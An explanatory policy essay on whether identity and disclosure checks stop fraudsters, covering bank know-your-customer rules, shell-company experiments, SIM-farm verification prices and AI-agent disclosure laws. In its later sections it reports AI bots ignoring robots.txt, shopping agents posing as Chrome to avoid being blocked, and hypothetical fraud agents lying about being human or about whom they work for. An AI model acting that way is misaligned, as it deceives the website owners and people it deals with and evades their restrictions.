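Banks have long had to make customer checks like those the FCC now proposes for phone carriers, and the evidence on how well they work is mostly discouraging. Authorities seize a tiny fraction of criminal money. When researchers emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, about one in twelve approaches led to an offer to set up a company without identity documents. But firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer, so governments can apparently enforce these checks if they want to.

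### What a bank checks

Suppose the bicycle shop applies for a business account. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, the bank has five jobs:

1. Identify the customer. The bank collects the shop's legal name, address and founding documents, and the names of the people who run it.
2. Verify those details against evidence such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation.
3. Find the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company. This person may not appear in its paperwork.
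4. Monitor the account for payments that don't fit the business.
5. Report suspicious activity to the authorities.

In theory, a bank that recognises a criminal refuses the account or reports the transactions, and police then freeze assets and make arrests, as 11:FS's *AML is the world's most ineffective policy experiment* describes. The standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose rules more than 180 countries have promised to follow. FATF wants banks to take a "risk-based approach", which means examining risky customers more closely than safe ones.

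A fraud group could get past the second job with a good forgery or a stolen passport. It could get past the third by paying somebody with a genuine passport to pose as the owner, which a bank may be unable to detect even if it is excellent at spotting forgeries.

### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the rough figures behind this. Criminals generate an estimated $3 trillion a year, and the rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of it:

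$3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1%

Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year, or about $100 for each dollar intercepted. Penalties cost them another $8 billion.

Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. Nobody can count criminal income directly, and the figure for intercepted money may be too low. According to U4's *The financial returns from anti-corruption and anti-money laundering initiatives*, the United States alone seized $7.7 billion through financial crime investigations in 2022. The compliance figure may overstate what the rules cost, because banks would check some customers anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

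Still, the errors would have to be enormous for the true interception rate to be high. If the American seizures were the world total, authorities would be intercepting 0.26% of criminal income, at a cost of $39 per dollar intercepted. Earlier official estimates cited by interest.co.nz are also low, at 0.2% worldwide in 2011 (United Nations) and 1.1% for Europe in 2016 (Europol).

A better objection is that interception is the wrong measure, because the rules can work without recovering any money. If KYC rules forced criminals to pay launderers an extra 1% on $3 trillion, criminals would lose $30 billion a year, ten times what authorities intercept, and none of that would appear in Pol's ratio. The rules may also deter some people from committing profitable crimes. And bank records help investigators trace accomplices and prove cases, even when the money is gone.

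These benefits are real in principle, but nobody has measured them well. Evidence on whether the rules have raised the price of laundering is little more than anecdote. The available data weakly suggest that the rules haven't suppressed much crime. The rules do help prosecutors convict some people who would otherwise escape, though fewer than supporters had hoped.

Officials disagree about what anti-money-laundering rules are for. When Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asked policymakers and prosecutors across the European Union, some said reducing crime, some said confiscating assets, and some said complying with FATF's recommendations, which a bank can do without hindering any criminals.

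### Honest customers who lose their accounts

Pol's $300 billion covers businesses' compliance costs, so it leaves out the harm to customers when a bank refuses them or closes their accounts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that American rules encourage banks to do this too readily. Its *Understanding Debanking* explains that each suspicious activity report counts against a customer, because a bank can face fines of hundreds of millions of dollars if it keeps an account that turns out to belong to a criminal.

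Suppose the bicycle shop's account earns its bank $200 a year. After an unusual payment, the bank estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that keeping the account will result in a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $1,000, so the bank does better by closing the account, even though the shop is almost certainly innocent.

The shop may never learn why its account was closed. Cato Institute (2025) blames confidentiality rules and wants Congress to abolish them. Secrecy keeps a real launderer from being warned in time to move the money, but it also stops an honest customer from correcting a mistake. A fraud group that loses one account, meanwhile, can apply elsewhere under another name.

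The rules can also harm whole areas. Cato cites a US Government Accountability Office report on banks near the southwest border, where the rules required more intensive monitoring. Compliance eventually became so expensive and risky that banks closed branches there. A shopkeeper who had never failed a check might then have to drive to another town to deposit cash.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

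Criminals often open accounts in the name of a shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business. Most shell companies are lawful, and many just hold assets. A buyer can often get one within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. If the firm that sets up the company never learns who owns it, investigators may be unable to trace a payment past the company.

In their 2012 report *Global Shell Games*, which became a book in 2014, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often such firms check customers' identities. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email said the consultant wanted a company to limit taxes and liability and to keep business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

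The researchers assigned the emails at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect differences in the customer. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In another, the consultant worked on government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, the consultant was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidelines treat as a warning sign for terrorist financing.

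The researchers took a certified copy of a photo ID as the international standard. Among the firms that replied, about a quarter required the certified copy, about 26% accepted something weaker, and 22% required no identity documents. The rest declined the business. One firm told a customer with the terrorist-financing profile that it could set up the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without asking for any documents.

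| Where the firms were | Approaches needed |
|---|---:|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Developing countries | 12.0 |
| Rich countries | 7.8 |

A later paper by the team puts the figure for rich countries at about ten, but the ranking is the same. This ranking contradicts the usual view of tax havens as the place to hide. Foreign countries had pressed tax havens for years to tighten their rules, while some of those countries did less at home. American firms were especially lax. In a separate sample of 1,722 of them, 41.5% of replies required no documents, and only ten firms asked for certified ones.

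Poor countries' better results suggest that checks are not too expensive to enforce. Findley and colleagues also report near-perfect records in several countries that regulate company-formation firms. But a criminal who can't get an untraceable company in Jersey can order one from Wyoming. If each email takes two minutes, the average search takes 16 minutes among firms in rich countries and 50 minutes among those in tax havens, which is little time for the fraud group.

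Obvious danger signs made little difference. Customers with the corruption profile needed 11.3 approaches, compared with 11.5 for the harmless profile and 18.5 for the terrorist-financing one. Reminding firms of the international rules had no clear effect. But in the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut the share of approaches that led to an offer without documents from 11.1% to 7.6%. That fits the research on deterrence, since an American firm has more reason to expect an investigation by the tax authority than by FATF.

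Most firms never replied, possibly because they were avoiding suspicious customers. To test this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so suspicion probably explains little of the silence. The team also didn't buy any companies, which is a more serious limitation because some firms that didn't seem to require documents might have asked for them before completing the sale.

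### Ten years of stricter rules

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had tightened their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Result of an approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
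| Weaker ID accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No ID required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Refusals rose, but a larger share of the firms willing to sell asked for no documents. The average number of approaches needed to find an untraceable company fell from about 11 to ten. The researchers are cautious about this change because they looked for firms more thoroughly the second time, and some of the original ones had closed. They are surely right that the figures don't show an improvement.

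Laws seemed to make some difference, as firms in the first round checked customers more often in countries with stricter rules. But strictness accounted for only about 17% of the variation between the countries compared, and the United States did far worse than its laws would suggest. A country's laws would therefore be a poor guide to whether the fraud group could buy a company there.

### Asking banks for accounts

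An untraceable company is much more useful with a bank account. The researchers next set up real companies in places with different reputations, including New Zealand, Delaware, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. They emailed about 5,000 banks, up to three times each, to ask for an account that could send and receive international transfers. Some messages stressed secrecy or mentioned penalties for breaking the rules. They also randomly varied the company's stated revenue, from $500,000 to $30 million.

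*Behavioural Institutionalism*, a draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The published study, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), concludes that banks hardly distinguished between risky and safe companies in whether they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. They also treated richer and poorer customers alike, so greed is not a good explanation. Findley and colleagues suspect that banks follow fixed routines, and that staff who work through a checklist don't consider who is asking.

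Banks did send fewer replies and more refusals to customers who insisted on secrecy and to an entity from Pakistan, which the team used to signal a risk of terrorist financing. But the banks still willing to deal with them did not check more carefully. This is the opposite of what FATF intends. Banks may turn away an honest charity in Pakistan without checking it, while a criminal with a company in New Zealand gets only the routine check.

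According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), about a third of the banks' replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a representative's passport could have been enough.

In 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. Findley and colleagues recount in their book that a court convicted the woman named in the company's paperwork of 74 counts of giving a false address, then let her go when it was clear that she knew of no other crimes. A perfect check of her passport would have confirmed that she existed, but investigators would not have learned from it who had ordered the weapons.

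An email is only the start of an application, and a bank might discover the real owner before opening the account. The experiment therefore measures what banks say they require, and some probably ask for more later.

### Registers of company owners

A government can also require companies to declare their beneficial owners in an official register. If the entries are true, each bank doesn't have to investigate ownership from scratch. Britain and the European Union promoted such registers during the 2010s but didn't require anyone to prove what they declared. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that the British register included entries for "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in Heaven, and "Mr XXXXXX".

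On 18 November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and controlling owners (officially "people with significant control") to verify their identity with Companies House, which runs the register. Existing companies had a year to comply. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites Companies House's estimate that 6 to 7 million people needed to verify their identity. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had told Companies House of their verified identity.

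Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had completed identity verification after one year. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives a more exact figure of 88.1% on 11 November, with another 11.4% on their way to compliance or enforcement. Young (2026), in *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*, reports that a London court fined three directors that September in the first such cases.

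The identity checks have been a nuisance for honest companies. If 6.5 million people each spent 15 minutes on them, that would total about 1.6 million hours. Some companies also missed the deadline for the annual statement that confirms their details, because it now has to include their directors' verification codes. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that the share of companies filing this statement on time dropped to 55%.

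The effect on criminals is much less clear. Nobody can now become a director by typing "Mr XXXXXX" into a form. A fraud group needs a stolen identity good enough to pass the check, or a real person willing to lend a name, and both are harder to get than an invented name. But a verified identity doesn't prove that the person controls the company. The 88.1% figure doesn't show whether the checks keep criminals out, just as a 99% registration rate wouldn't show this for AI agents. A better test would be to count how many of the companies that police link to fraud each year had verified directors who turned out to be fronts.

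The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all American companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in 2026 and promised to delete the information that Americans had already filed (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) gives 14 August 2026 as the final rule's effective date.

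The Treasury made a version of the argument that rules burden only the honest. It said the requirement had burdened millions of law-abiding owners and that dropping it would not compromise national security. The burden was real, and a criminal could have lied on the form. But the narrower rule is easier to avoid than the old one, because a foreign criminal can form an American company instead of registering a foreign one. The shopping experiment found that American incorporation services were among the easiest in the world to use anonymously.

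### The price of a fake phone verification

Most online platforms use a much lighter identity check. They text a code to a phone number, and whoever enters the code gets the account. The aim is to require a separate phone number for each account, so that an ordinary person can use the number they already have but a fraudster who wants 1,000 accounts has to buy 1,000 numbers.

Vendors sell those phone numbers cheaply using SIM farms, banks of equipment that hold hundreds or thousands of SIM cards. When a platform texts a code to one of the numbers, the vendor passes it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, Science, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The team identified 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most web traffic,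 and uses four at a time to calculate prices.

The University of Cambridge published average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column compares the cost of 1,000 accounts with the $60,000 that the fraud group makes in a year.

| Country of the number | Price per verification | 1,000 accounts | Share of the group's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | 8.2% |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | 5.4% |
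| United States | $0.26 | $260 | 0.4% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | 0.2% |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | 0.1% |

Even the Japanese price would not stop the group if it had to pay only once. But if platforms closed every fake account after a month, the group would spend $59,160 a year on verification with Japanese phone numbers. It would keep $840, less than its expected penalty of $5,000, so it would give up. With British numbers, it would spend $1,200 a year and carry on.

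But the group doesn't have to use Japanese numbers. Someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to discuss an American election, and few readers will know. On WhatsApp and Telegram the number is visible, so an account that is supposed to belong to a local needs a local number. The Cambridge team looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying them. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections.

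A 15% price rise is useful as a warning but is not much of an obstacle. WhatsApp verifications cost $1.02 on average worldwide, so 1,000 of them would cost about $150 more.

List prices can also be misleading, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers come from companies that supply them to businesses by the thousand. The data attached to a number often reveals this, so many platforms block virtual numbers. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks the same as any other customer's.

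If a vendor charged for failures, a virtual number at 10 cents with a 21% success rate would cost about 48 cents per working account, while a physical number at 40 cents with a 90% success rate would cost about 44 cents. By blocking virtual numbers, a platform can therefore make fake accounts several times more expensive without asking honest users for anything, though it will turn away some people who use internet phone services for ordinary reasons.

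This fits the 2014 study of phone-verified Google accounts, in which account prices stopped falling when Google penalised the carriers that sellers abused most. In both cases, distinguishing between phone numbers mattered more than asking for one.

### ID rules or expensive SIM cards?

The University of Cambridge attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Knowing how much each contributes would be useful, because a government can introduce an ID rule but would have trouble justifying a tax on phone numbers. A comparison of five countries can't separate the two. Low prices in the United States and Britain could reflect either factor, since people there can buy prepaid SIM cards without ID and the cards can be very cheap.

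The retail price of a SIM card seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because vendors can use one card for hundreds of platforms. If a vendor sold 100 verifications from one card at the average Japanese price, it would take in $493, many times what the card costs. Competition should push the price down unless something makes the cards hard to get in bulk, as an ID rule might. Japanese numbers could also be expensive because vendors sell few verifications from each card or because carriers cut the cards off quickly.

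Russia also requires ID from people who buy SIM cards, yet its verifications were the cheapest of the five, which is a strong reason not to credit ID rules by themselves. People must be getting around the rule through some combination of cheap cards, careless dealers and registrations in other people's names. As with shell companies, what the law requires is a poor guide to what a buyer has to do.

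A later Russian law had a more visible effect. It banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The loss of Russian numbers matters for apps that display the number, but a buyer who wanted Facebook accounts could choose numbers from another country.

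In April 2025 Britain passed a law banning SIM farms, the first in Europe according to the University of Cambridge. The law had not taken effect when the index appeared that December, so the British price of 10 cents is a baseline for judging the ban. If the ban works, British WhatsApp and Telegram verifications should become more expensive and fewer should be on offer. A rise in the price of British Facebook verifications would matter less, because buyers could switch to foreign numbers.

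A ban on SIM farms burdens honest people much less than an ID rule does. Few of them own a machine that holds hundreds of SIM cards, but nearly everyone has a phone, including people without a passport and people with good reason to hide from an abusive partner or a government.

### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify people's real identities before letting them post, usually through their national registration numbers, in order to reduce abuse. Users could still appear under a nickname, but the police could find out who they were.

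Malicious comments fell only slightly, from 13.9% of all comments in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the country's regulator. Comparing two years can't show that the rule caused the drop. On a site with 1,000,000 comments, the drop would mean 9,000 fewer malicious ones, but the people who wrote the 861,000 comments that were already harmless would also have to identify themselves.

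The rule also gave websites a reason to store personal data that they would not otherwise have needed. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Criminals can use stolen personal details to pass identity checks in someone else's name, so a rule of this kind can make evasion easier. In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the rule down. It found no clear fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites, where the rule did not apply.

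## Does making agents disclose themselves expose deceptive ones?

A disclosure rule requires much less than South Korea's real-name rule did. An agent only has to say that it is an AI and, in stricter versions, name the person or company it acts for, without anyone showing an identity document. This makes the rule easy to comply with, but agents make the statement themselves, so a deceptive one can leave it out or lie. The evidence so far suggests that these rules help people who deal with honest businesses but do little to expose dishonest operators.

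### The duty in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and not on the business that uses it. It does not apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

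Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Providers that can't predict whether their agents will deal with people must design them to disclose themselves whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The duty doesn't cover machine-to-machine exchanges that never reach a person.

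The requirement to name the operator has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider whose agents disclose that they are AI but not who operates them might win in court.

The bicycle shop has little to do under this rule. When its agent emails a wholesaler's sales staff, the message should say that an AI agent wrote it for the shop, and the agent's provider can make the agent add this automatically. Most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had no documented default for disclosure. Disclosure by default should help with careless operators because it covers all of a product's customers, including those who have never heard of the AI Act.

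On paper, the duty also covers the fraud group, because an organisation that builds an AI system for its own use counts as a provider. Open-source systems are covered too, but a company that releases only a component, such as a model, is exempt. If the group downloads an open-weight model and builds 1,000 agents with it, the group, rather than the model's developer, is responsible for the disclosure. The duty applies even if the group is outside the EU, provided it aims its agents at people inside it.

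National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the disclosure duty for most providers, and the EU's AI Office enforces it for companies that supply both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Their powers took effect on the same day as the duty, according to the European Commission (2026). Anyone can complain to an authority about a violation, but a victim who knows only a username and a cryptocurrency address can't tell the authority whom to fine.

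Even if the authority found the group, the fine might be small. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small businesses it is whichever is lower. The fraud group takes in $100,000 a year before expenses. If the authority treated it as a small business, the most it could fine the group would be:

$100,000 × 0.03 = $3,000

That is 5% of the group's $60,000 profit. The penalties for fraud itself would matter far more.

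### California's bot law

California has had a narrower rule since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The rule applies only if the operator is also knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

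There is no well-known case in which California has enforced this law, which is unsurprising given how it is designed. A prosecutor has to prove both that the operator intended to mislead people about the bot and that the operator knowingly deceived them about the message. Someone with that much evidence against a seller could probably bring an ordinary consumer fraud case. The law also places no duty on the platforms that carry the messages, although they are in the best position to notice that one person is running 1,000 accounts.

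Seven years of California's law have produced no famous cases, so they provide almost no evidence that a disclosure law can catch people who set out to deceive. The law may still have led some companies to label their customer service bots, and nobody would need to sue those companies. The European version would be easier to use as an extra charge, because an authority needs to show that a system failed to inform people but doesn't need to prove a plan to cheat them.

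### How self-declaration has worked on the web

Since the 1990s, websites have relied on bots to identify themselves. Each request to a website normally includes a line of text called the user-agent string, which names the software that sent the request. Google's browser sends the name Chrome, for example, and a crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data sends the name GPTBot. But programmers can make their software send any name they like.

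A website can use these names in a public file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each bot may or may not visit. A well-behaved bot reads the rules for its name and stays away from the forbidden pages, but the file can't block a bot that ignores it.

Many websites have robots.txt rules for AI companies. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for GPTBot at almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites in July 2025. Most such rules restrict access. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found GPTBot named in 703 of 4,261 robots.txt files scanned that October, and 546 of the 703 (78%) disallowed it from at least part of the site.

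For *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University studied 130 bots that declared themselves in the university's web logs over 40 days, and changed the robots.txt instructions during that time to see how the bots would respond. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. Some kinds of bot, including crawlers for AI search services, rarely checked the file at all.

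One university's websites may not be typical, but the researchers controlled the instructions, so they could see whether a bot's behaviour changed when the instructions did. An ordinary count of violations would treat a bot as obedient even if it stayed away from a page only because it had no interest in it.

TollBit, a company that monitors AI bots for publishers, has measured this on a larger scale. It reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 (TollBit, 2025). A later TollBit report, covering the first half of 2026, found that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages they had been told to avoid, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). That figure covers only one type of bot in one region, so it can't show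 whether the overall rate rose or fell after 2025.

TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it sells publishers tools to control and charge for bot access. It also counts a violation when an agent fetches a forbidden page at a user's request. Some AI companies argue that robots.txt was written for crawlers that roam the web on their own, and that software opening one page for one person is more like a browser. An agent that fetches a forbidden page for its user under its own name breaks the website's rule but doesn't deceive anyone.

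The bigger problem is that these rates mainly describe bots that can be recognised. Suppose declared bots send a website 10,000 requests and break its rules in 13.26% of them, or 1,326 times. Suppose another 5,000 requests come from bots that call themselves Chrome, and all of these break the rules. The true violation rate is then:

(1,326 + 5,000) ÷ 15,000 = 42%

The website's owner would still see 13%. If the declared bots improved, the owner would see the rate fall, even if the disguised bots were multiplying.

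Disguised agents are probably common. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) warned that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet look human in a website's records because they appear as Chrome, load advertisements and solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Six of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also presented themselves much as Chrome does. By late 2025, the sites TollBit monitors recorded one AI visit for every 31 human visits, according to Digiday, but agents probably made some of the visits counted as human.

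A fraudster's agent can also give a false name, such as that of a well-known company's shopping agent that a website welcomes. If the company publishes a list of its internet addresses, the website can check whether the request came from one of them, and cryptographically signed identities could make the check more reliable. The website is then relying on verification, and the name alone adds little.

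### When the absence of a label reassures people

A private message is harder to check than a visit to a website, since most recipients have no server records. They may reason that AI agents now have to identify themselves, so a message without a label must come from a person. Researchers call this an implied authenticity effect, and it would mean that honest operators' disclosures help those who don't disclose.

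Suppose people in one town receive 1,000 messages from strangers. Humans wrote 500 of them, honest agents wrote 490, and the fraud group's agents wrote 10. None of the humans is a fraudster, and the group never labels its messages.

| Honest agents that disclose | Unlabelled messages | Written by AI | Fraudulent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 755 | 33.8% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 559 | 10.6% | 1.8% |
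| 100% | 510 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

As more honest agents disclose themselves, an unlabelled message becomes much more likely to come from a human. It also becomes twice as likely to be fraudulent, because honest agents leave the unlabelled group while fraudsters stay in it. Someone who understood this would become a little more careful with unlabelled messages, but someone who relaxed because the sender was probably human would become less careful. That mistake would be most tempting when nearly all honest agents disclosed themselves.

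When most operators disclose their agents, investigators have less traffic to search for deceptive ones. But victims may be worse off, because they are more likely to assume that a message without a disclosure comes from a human.

The idea comes from research on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed headlines to 5,271 people. Some participants saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a control group saw no warnings. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But participants who saw warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than the control group did, presumably because they thought someone had checked them.

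An experiment at ICWSM 2026, a conference on social media, measured a similar spillover from AI labels. The labels' effect on unlabelled material was about one-fifth as large as their direct effect on labelled material. At that ratio, if labels made people 20 percentage points more likely to think that AI had produced the labelled material, they would make people 4 points less likely to think so of unlabelled material.

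A difference of four points could matter to the fraud group, whose million messages find only 50 victims, who lose $2,000 each. If unlabelled messages became 5% more convincing, the group would take in another $5,000 at no extra cost, raising its profit by about 8%, from $60,000 to $65,000. Nobody has shown that AI labels increase fraud by this much, or at all. People in an experiment rate material that researchers give them, while a fraud victim may exchange messages with an agent for weeks and have many other reasons to trust it.

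Pennycook and colleagues also found a possible remedy in a second experiment, with 1,568 people, where they marked some true headlines as verified by fact-checkers. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because an unmarked headline no longer looked as though it had passed a check. The equivalent for messages would be a mark for verified senders, so that a stranger without one looked unverified instead of human. This would be much more work for honest people than a line of text is, since they would need the mark too.

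### What a label tells the recipient

People seem to believe AI labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it.

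Participants moved towards the message's position by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were, how accurate participants thought they were, or whether participants would share them. A disclosure rule aimed at political persuasion might therefore achieve little even if every propagandist obeyed it.

This finding probably doesn't extend to every kind of deception. An argument about student athletes can be just as good if a machine wrote it, but a romance scam depends on the victim believing that someone loves them. An agent running such a scam would lose most of its victims if it disclosed that it was software, so it won't. Other frauds could still work after disclosure. Customers know that banks use AI agents, so a fraudster's agent could truthfully say that it is an AI and falsely say that it works for the victim's bank.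 The first statement might even make the second more believable.

Disclosure has a clearer benefit when the operator is honest. A customer who knows that an airline's agent is an AI can ask for a human before accepting its word on a refund. A wholesaler who receives an odd order for 4,000 bicycle bells can check with the shop before shipping them, if the agent has named the shop. And if an honest company's agent starts to misbehave, the people dealing with it know whom to call. In these cases disclosure helps people make better decisions and correct mistakes sooner, but it doesn't expose a deceiver.

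A disclosure duty also gives authorities another violation to pursue against operators they can find, such as a company that passes off its AI sales agents as human staff. This could deter opportunists, especially if they were easy to catch. An inspector could, for instance, start conversations with companies' agents and record whether they disclose that they are AI. The inspector would need only a list of companies, since a company that wants customers has to be easy to contact.

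### Honest agents that get turned away

The line of text takes almost no effort to write, but an agent that identifies itself is easy to refuse. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% over the year to mid-2025. SEOmator found that in September 2026, websites answered 23.8% of crawlers' requests with a code that means access is forbidden. If wholesalers refused declared shopping agents at that rate, the bicycle shop's agent would lose about five of every 20 suppliers it tried to compare. Wholesalers might well refuse fewer, since a shopping agent brings them a customer and a crawler usually doesn't.

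Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity shows how the prospect of being blocked can affect a company's choice to disclose its agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

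Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet assistant in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome. Amazon claimed that this broke federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

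On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool rather than a person. The user's own browser communicated with Amazon, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. The court stressed that its decision covered only this law and this product's design. An agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently.

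On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). On 10 September, the court refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Relying on contract law may work better, because the judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Goldman's blog.

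The August decision left Amazon without a quick remedy under hacking law against an agent that looks like a browser, though it did not give agents a right to use Amazon or to lie about what they are. The EU's disclosure duty might not help Amazon much either, because it protects people, and an agent that clicks through an online checkout may never deal with a person.

Amazon has also shown that it can sometimes stop an agent that doesn't identify itself. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details, Constantin reports. Meta had already said that Muse could not see people's passwords. But Amazon's engineers can easily study a famous, publicly launched product, whereas the fraud group can keep its software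 private and change it whenever a website starts detecting it.

Besides raising security concerns, Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. A retailer that earns money by influencing what shoppers see has a reason to refuse even an honest agent. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. If websites refuse declared agents but disguised ones can still shop, developers who mean no harm will be tempted to disguise theirs. Websites would then find it harder to tell harmless agents from the fraud group's.

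Websites could make honest developers less tempted to disguise their agents by letting declared agents do ordinary things, such as compare prices, and refusing them only where they cause a specific problem. A legislature could also require large retailers to admit agents that identify themselves and meet basic security standards. Either policy would give honest developers a reason to disclose, but a fraud group would have no reason to do so unless websites could also recognise and refuse disguised agents.

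## Can watermarks catch people who want to hide AI use?

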